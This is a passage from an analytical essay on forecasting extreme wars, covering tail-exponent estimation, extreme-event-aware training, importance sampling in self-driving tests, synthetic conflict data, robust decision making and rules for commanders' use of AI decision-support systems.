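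Here Y is a war's death toll, x is the excess over the threshold, σ sets the scale, and ξ is the shape parameter, which equals 1/a for a power law. If ξ is zero, the curve becomes an exponential. If ξ is negative, no war can exceed the threshold by more than −σ/ξ. Once the analyst has estimated σ and ξ, the formula gives a probability for any size, including sizes that have never occurred.

The running example has a minimum of 1,000 deaths and a tail exponent of 0.5, which corresponds to u = 1,000, σ = 2,000 and ξ = 2. In this example, the chance that a war exceeds ten million deaths is 1 per cent. With an exponent of 0.7, it would be about 0.16 per cent. At Clauset's rate of one new interstate war every 1.91 years, the average wait for a war of that size would rise from about 190 years to about 1,200. With the cutoff at eight billion deaths, the same change in exponent would lower the mean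 from 2.8 million deaths per war to about 270,000.

These two exponents can barely be distinguished with a record of 95 wars. For large samples, Belzile and Davison give a standard error for ξ that works out as (1 + ξ)/√n, where n is the number of wars above the threshold. With ξ at 2 and all 95 wars included, the standard error is 0.31. The 95 per cent interval for ξ runs from about 1.4 to 2.6, which corresponds to values of a between 0.38 and 0.72.

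The analyst can narrow the interval by assuming an exact power law from 1,000 deaths upwards. That leaves one number to estimate, and the standard error drops to ξ/√n, or 0.21. The interval for a becomes 0.42 to 0.63, which rules out 0.7. But the extra precision comes entirely from the assumption, and Clauset found that the smaller wars don't quite follow a power law.

### Choosing the threshold

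A low threshold lets the many smaller wars dominate the fit, as in the dispute over the far tail, while a high one leaves very few wars to fit. The table shows how few remain in the running example.

| Threshold, deaths | Wars above it, out of 95 | 95% interval for a |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 95 | 0.38 to 0.72 |
| 10,000 | about 30 | 0.33 to 1.08 |
| 100,000 | 9 or 10 | too few to fit |

Belzile and Davison put the practical minimum at around 20 cases. With a threshold of 10,000, the interval already includes values above 1, so the analyst can't tell whether the mean is finite. Even these intervals are probably less reliable than they look, because the formula used to calculate them can be inaccurate in small samples.

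Belzile and Davison review more than 40 procedures for choosing a threshold and note that analysts often pick one and ignore the uncertainty this adds. A popular check is to plot the average excess over a threshold against the threshold itself. The points should lie on a straight line if the generalised Pareto distribution fits. *Statistical Consequences of Fat Tails* (2020) applies this check to war deaths. The plot slopes upwards from a threshold of 5,000 deaths, but the book uses 50,000 for a better fit.

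The straight-line rule holds only when ξ is below 1, because otherwise the average excess is infinite. For war deaths ξ appears to be well above 1, so an upward slope is good evidence of a heavy tail but does not reliably show where the curve begins to fit. It makes more sense to fit the curve at many thresholds and check whether the estimate of ξ stabilizes.

The method can do more with better data, such as rainfall records. Belzile and Davison analysed 3,311 wet summer days in Padua between 1878 and 2016. The estimate of ξ varied a good deal with the threshold, but the standard fit's estimate of the rainfall to expect once in 100 years was almost the same at every threshold. A second estimate, which used Hill's formula, rose steadily as the fit included more ordinary days. Hill's formula is the reciprocal of the formula for a that Clauset, Shalizi and Newman applied to wars.

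The Padua series is longer than 100 years, so the data cover events of the size in question. For a war with a billion deaths, the analyst has to assume that ξ stays the same far beyond the largest case. Belzile and Davison give an example in which it doesn't. In theory, the excesses of a bell curve approach an exponential, where ξ is zero, but so slowly that any realistic sample gives a negative ξ. The fitted value describes the range the data cover, and ξ may be different beyond it.

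### Learning from extreme inputs

A fitted curve gives every crisis the same risk. To identify the more dangerous crises, a model must also use inputs such as troop numbers. Clémençon and Sabourin review methods that keep only the cases with the largest inputs, put the inputs on a common scale, and learn from the inputs' proportions instead of their absolute size.

These methods assume regular variation, under which the mix of proportions among the inputs settles into a stable pattern as the inputs grow. If the outcome also depends on the proportions in a stable way, a rule learned from a mobilisation of 100,000 troops and 50 aircraft can carry over to one of a million troops and 500 aircraft. The error bounds often leave out the bias from using cases that aren't extreme enough, because under this assumption the bias disappears once the threshold for counting a case as extreme is high enough.

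This is often reasonable for floods, but it is harder to defend for wars between great powers, because a mobilisation ten times as large may bring in allies or nuclear weapons that played no part in the smaller ones.

### Training a model to match an assumed tail

Chang and Sapsis, whose theorem on models trained without extremes came up earlier, also propose a remedy. They call it extreme event aware learning, or η-learning. The developer supplies an assumed distribution of outcomes, ν₀, and training minimises

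(1/n) Σ ℓ(f(x_i), y_i) + λ · W₁(predictions of f, ν₀)

The first part is the ordinary average loss. The second is a penalty for any gap between the distribution of the model's predictions and the assumed one, and λ sets how much the penalty counts. For a single quantity such as deaths, the distance W₁ is easy to calculate. It is the average gap between the two distributions' quantiles, which are the values that given shares of cases fall below:

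W₁ = ∫₀¹ |Q_f(q) − Q₀(q)| dq

Chang and Sapsis compare only the top few per cent of the quantiles, since the ordinary loss already fits the rest. The developer also needs a large set of inputs, but not their outcomes. The algorithm ranks these inputs by the model's current predictions and pushes the highest predictions towards the highest values in ν₀. If the model's top prediction among 1,000 possible wars were a million deaths and the corresponding value in ν₀ were a billion, the penalty would push that prediction up.

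Early in training, the ranking is still poor, so the penalty may inflate ordinary cases. The developer therefore trains the model on the ordinary loss first and adds the penalty afterwards.

### The rainfall test

The main test used daily maps of heavy rainfall over part of the United States from 1999 to 2023. A network had to turn a coarse map of 8 by 16 points into a fine one of 80 by 160. It trained on only 180 days of paired maps. The penalty compared the highest rainfall on each predicted map with ν₀ over roughly the top 1 per cent of days.

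The network trained without the penalty missed the tail almost completely, while the one trained with it matched the true tail closely. The network trained with the penalty also did better on a measure the penalty hadn't targeted, the average rainfall at points above a high threshold.

However, it predicted individual days less accurately than the ordinary network. Its typical error at each point on the map was 8 per cent larger across all 9,044 days, and 9 to 10 per cent larger even on the days with the most extreme rainfall. The network often put the heaviest rain in the wrong place, and in one example it predicted an extreme on a day that had none.

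The reason is that the assumed distribution contains the height of the missing peak but not its location. Chang and Sapsis also trained 20 networks with the penalty on the earlier hidden-peak demonstration, varying only their random starting values. The networks' highest points were typically 4.0 units from the average position of those points, although the true peak was only 2.9 units from the centre of the map.

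A conflict model trained this way could produce the right number of enormous wars but assign them to the wrong countries. Its output might still be useful to someone planning hospital capacity for a whole alliance, but it could harm a government that trusted its prediction of which two states were most likely to fight such a war.

### Where the assumed tail comes from

In the main rainfall test, ν₀ came from the fine maps for all 25 years, while the network trained on half a year. The developers therefore had about 50 times as much data on how large the extremes were as on what came before them. The same ratio for the 95 interstate wars would require the death tolls of about 4,750 wars, which would take about nine thousand years to accumulate at the historical rate.

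The closest real substitute is probably Cirillo and Taleb's list of 565 conflicts. Historians have rough death tolls for them but lack most of the inputs that a modern model needs. η-learning can use such incomplete data. But the list is only about six times as long as the modern list, and using it requires assuming that Roman and medieval wars had the same tail as wars between industrial states.

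When nothing better is available, Chang and Sapsis suggest assuming a plausible distribution and seeing what it implies. When they tried this with a tail deliberately heavier than the true one, the predicted rainfall shifted towards that tail. In a separate test they moved the assumed tail in steps from too light to much too heavy, and the typical error on the maps rose by 21 per cent. They stress that such results show what an assumption implies and are not evidence for it. They also suggest training against a set of plausible tails.

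For wars, the choice would matter far more than it did for rain. The W₁ distance needs a finite mean, so the analyst would have to cut off the power law, and the result would depend heavily on the cutoff. Even with the cutoff fixed at eight billion, changing the exponent from 0.5 to 0.7 changes the assumed mean tenfold.

### Simulating dangerous cases on the road

A simulator can produce dangerous cases on demand. Developers of self-driving cars rely on this because serious crashes are too rare to test for on real roads. In the United States, roughly one person dies for every 80 million miles driven. A self-driving car would have to cover about 240 million miles without a death before we could be 95 per cent confident that its death rate was lower than the national rate.

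Suppose a pedestrian steps out from behind a parked van on one drive in 10,000, and the car hits the pedestrian in one of every 100 such cases. The true rate is one crash of this kind per million drives. A simulator that copied ordinary traffic would need 100 million drives to produce about 100 crashes. If every simulated drive includes the pedestrian, 10,000 drives are enough, and the tester divides the resulting crash rate by 10,000 to estimate the true rate.

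This is the importance sampling mentioned earlier. In general, the crash rate is the average, over all simulated drives, of

(1 if the car crashes, otherwise 0) × p(x)/q(x)

where p(x) is the probability of situation x on real roads and q(x) is its probability in the simulator. In the example, p(x)/q(x) is 1/10,000.

The method needs a realistic simulator and a good estimate of p(x). If pedestrians step out ten times as often as the tester thinks, the estimated crash rate is ten times too low. If the simulator leaves out a danger, that danger adds nothing to the estimate. Training an adversary, as researchers did against KataGo, can uncover dangers that no tester thought of, but it doesn't show how often they would arise in normal use.

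Real driving can correct many of these errors. Waymo's driverless cars passed 100 million miles in 2025. If the average drive were ten miles long, those miles would include about 1,000 of the pedestrians in the example and about ten crashes, which is enough to check the first number well and the second roughly.

Nothing similar exists for great wars. To simulate nuclear crises, an analyst would need to know how often a border clash coincides with, say, a failed warning system and a leader who would rather fight than back down. The analyst would have to guess p(x) for each such combination, and more computing would not improve the guess.

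Some military problems are much closer to driving. In *Not Oracles of the Battlefield*, Probasco, Burtell and colleagues (2024) accept simulated data for missiles, tanks, planes and ships, because engineers understand the mechanics and can test the simulation against the real thing. They doubt that simulated data works for almost any social or political question. They also cite a review showing that, apart from physics-based models, few models of battles or campaigns have ever been adequately validated.

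### Wargames and synthetic wars

Wargames are the traditional way to study wars that haven't happened. Players may find moves no analyst had listed, and a developer could use records of the games as extra training cases. But whoever writes the scenario decides how severe the crisis is and what counts as winning. A model trained on many games like League and Dawson's would learn a rate of nuclear use that depended on how often the designers told one side to win.

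The most ambitious proposal for synthetic conflict data is the programme that Balakrishnan and colleagues recommend to Britain and the United States. It begins with the data collection described earlier. Agencies and companies would then build several separate models, some from open sources and others from secret ones, for analysts to compare. One academic whom the researchers interviewed said the models wouldn't have to be accurate at this stage as long as they made analysts think.

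The last phase is a single simulation platform. It would combine everything known about what causes and prevents conflict, add synthetic data to the historical record, and run tens of thousands of times to show the different ways a war might start. Balakrishnan and colleagues say this will be possible only once researchers have a "standard model of conflict", which would explain conflict about as reliably as physics explains atoms. That condition is very demanding, and meeting it would already solve most of the problem of missing data.

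Synthetic data can make an estimate look far more certain than it is. Suppose a developer adds 10,000 simulated wars to the 95 real ones, and the simulator's death tolls have a tail exponent of 0.7. About 16 of the simulated wars would exceed ten million deaths. Because the real wars make up less than 1 per cent of the data, the fitted exponent would be very close to 0.7, with a standard error of about 0.007. If the simulator used 0.5 instead, about 100 simulated wars would exceed ten million deaths, and the fit would look just as precise, even though both estimates mostly reproduce the exponent chosen for the simulator.

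Balakrishnan and colleagues suggest validating models by giving them only the information that analysts had before Pearl Harbor, the September 11 attacks or the Arab Spring, and seeing what the models predict. They also want tests on conflicts that could have broken out but didn't, which would reveal false alarms. Both ideas are sensible, but there are few famous surprises to test on, and the people building the simulator know how each one ended. A language model inside the platform would probably have been trained on accounts of them too.

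The platform would also be expensive. The report quotes industry forecasts, made before 2026, that training a leading AI model might cost $10 billion that year, and it warns that even larger investments might not be enough for the final phase.

Balakrishnan and colleagues also describe a more modest goal, which seems more promising. An AI system could watch for conditions that make conflict likely and, after a shock, quickly list how events might develop. They compare this to tracking the dry wood and predicting the path of a forest fire without predicting when someone will strike the match. Planners can use such a list to check how their plans would fare in each case, even if nobody trusts the probabilities attached to it.

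### Plans that work for a range of tails

Robust decision making, a method developed at RAND, turns that question into a procedure. Analysts write down several candidate plans and many scenarios, often thousands, that vary everything they are unsure about. They calculate how each plan does in each scenario and look for the conditions in which it fails badly. They then change the plan to deal with those conditions and repeat the process. They never have to agree on how likely each scenario is.

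An example shows how this can avoid the dispute over the tail exponent. Suppose a war with more than ten million deaths would do 1,000 units of harm to an unprepared country. Modest preparations cost 2 units and reduce the harm to 400. Heavy preparations cost 8 and reduce it to 200. The table gives the expected loss per war, including the cost of preparing, for three values of the tail exponent a in or near the range consistent with data on 95 wars.

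| Plan | a = 0.7 (0.16% chance) | a = 0.5 (1% chance) | a = 0.38 (3% chance) | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No preparations | 1.6 | 10 | 30 | 16 |
| Modest preparations | 2.6 | 6 | 14 | 1 |
| Heavy preparations | 8.3 | 10 | 14 | 6.7 |

Regret is the difference between a plan's loss and the loss from the best plan for that column. Modest preparations are at most about 1 unit worse than the best plan, whichever exponent is right, and they are the best plan whenever the chance of such a war is between about 0.33 and 3 per cent. A government can therefore choose them without knowing the exponent, as long as it can judge that the chance probably lies in that range. A short record can sometimes support that judgement.

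For simplicity, the example fixes the average harm of a great war, but that average also depends on the tail, although less strongly than the probability does. With the cutoff at eight billion deaths, wars that kill more than ten million people kill about 280 million on average if a is 0.5 and about 150 million if a is 0.7.

A more serious weakness is that someone has to choose the scenarios. Suppose an analyst adds one in which the chance of a great war is 50 per cent. The loss is then 202 with modest preparations and 108 with heavy ones, so the largest regret for modest preparations rises from 1 to 94, and heavy preparations become the most robust plan. Leaving that scenario out is reasonable only because it is so implausible, which is a judgement about probability. The method therefore needs some knowledge of the tail, though much less than a forecast does.

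It also performs somewhat worse in the most likely case. If a really is 0.7, the country in the example pays about 1 unit per war for preparations it didn't need. A government may find that expense hard to justify to taxpayers during a long peace. An opponent who learns the plan may also look for a situation that none of the scenarios included.

### Limits on the worst loss

Another approach is to limit how much harm a wrong forecast can do. Suppose a forecasting system lets an army withdraw all the guards from a quiet border, which saves 10 units a year, but an unexpected attack on the empty border would cause a loss of 5,000. Relying on the system is worthwhile only if the chance of such an attack is below 0.2 per cent a year. If the army keeps a minimum garrison whatever the forecast, the saving falls to 6 units, but the loss from an attack falls to 500. Relying on the system is then worthwhile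 as long as the chance is below 1.2 per cent a year, six times the previous limit.

The army gives up 4 units of savings every year. In return, the decision depends much less on a probability that nobody can measure well. This works only if the minimum garrison limits the loss, which it may not do if an opponent attacks with far more force than the planners imagined, as Hamas did in 2023.

Simpson, Oosthuizen and colleagues (2021), in *Agile, Antifragile, Artificial–Intelligence–Enabled Command and Control*, apply a similar idea to a whole command system. They warn of a "fragility trap", in which an army hands decisions to AI to gain speed and becomes more exposed to rare shocks. They object to optimising for any single goal, such as fast decisions. They want command systems that keep several options and spare capacity, and that limit losses while staying ready to exploit opportunities. They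 also want these systems to deliberately expose themselves to small shocks to learn from them.

This is a design argument rather than an experiment, so it doesn't show that such a system would do better in a war. The advice on spare capacity is the most convincing part, because a reserve can help against an attack that nobody foresaw. Learning from small shocks has the same weakness as training on small wars. An army that practises coping with broken radio links will get better at that, but the practice may help very little if an enemy destroys its headquarters.

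Some losses cannot be limited to an acceptable level. If a mistaken warning could lead to a nuclear launch, the only effective limit is to keep the warning system from triggering a launch, whatever its measured accuracy. This makes the response slower if the warning is real.

### Rules for when to use a system

To make these choices, Probasco and colleagues at CSET suggest that commanders ask what each system is for, whether its training data support its conclusions, and how well its operators understand its output. They want extra scrutiny of any system that makes predictions, unless the predictions rest on well-understood physical laws and directly applicable data. A program that calculates where a ballistic missile will land would qualify for that exception, while one that predicts an uprising from social media posts would have much more trouble qualifying.

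If a system passes, the commander should still set the time, place and circumstances in which units may use it. The decision should be reversible, and the commander should restrict or withdraw the system when changed conditions could affect its performance. The US Navy does something similar with its Close-in Weapons System, a gun that defends ships against incoming missiles. The gun can fire by itself, but crews turn on that setting only under strict conditions and follow a set procedure.

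CSET also recommends training and testing operators, certifying units regularly, appointing an officer responsible for AI in each unit, and keeping a record of failures. These measures would help most with systems that armies use every day, since frequent use produces enough failures to learn from. But a unit could pass every inspection for 20 years without anyone learning how its warning system behaves in a major war.

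Probasco and colleagues prefer a system to report that unrest followed in 90 per cent of past cases with the same indicators than to state a 90 per cent chance of an uprising. For rare events, the system should also give the number of cases. The figure is fairly reliable if it comes from 900 cases out of 1,000, but if it comes from nine out of ten, the true rate could easily be anywhere from about 56 to nearly 100 per cent.

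Writing for CSET, Probasco and colleagues suggest that some decision support systems may be best suited to only the most extreme situations, when commanders are willing to accept more risk. That makes sense for a ship's gun that shoots at incoming missiles, because a missile obeys the same physics in every war. It makes much less sense for a system that predicts what an enemy will do, because it has the least training data on extreme situations.

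The rules may also be hardest to keep when they matter most. Operators can't always see that a system's performance has worsened, and a surprise attack may change conditions before anyone thinks of switching the system off. Pressure to act quickly can also make people less strict about the rules. The 2024 paper cites a press report that Israel checked the output of its Lavender and Gospel targeting systems extensively before October 2023, but relaxed that oversight after the Hamas attack.

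An army that refused to use AI tools for targeting because they can't predict world wars would give up a large advantage for no good reason. Mikolic-Torreira and Probasco quote Admiral Brad Cooper, who wrote in March 2026 that these tools can do in seconds work that used to take hours or even days.

The savings can also make the rule about reversibility harder to follow. If a small team with an AI system has replaced a large targeting staff, a commander who switches the system off in a crisis has only the small team to do the work. To keep switching it off a workable option, the army would have to pay and train many more people than it needs on an ordinary day.
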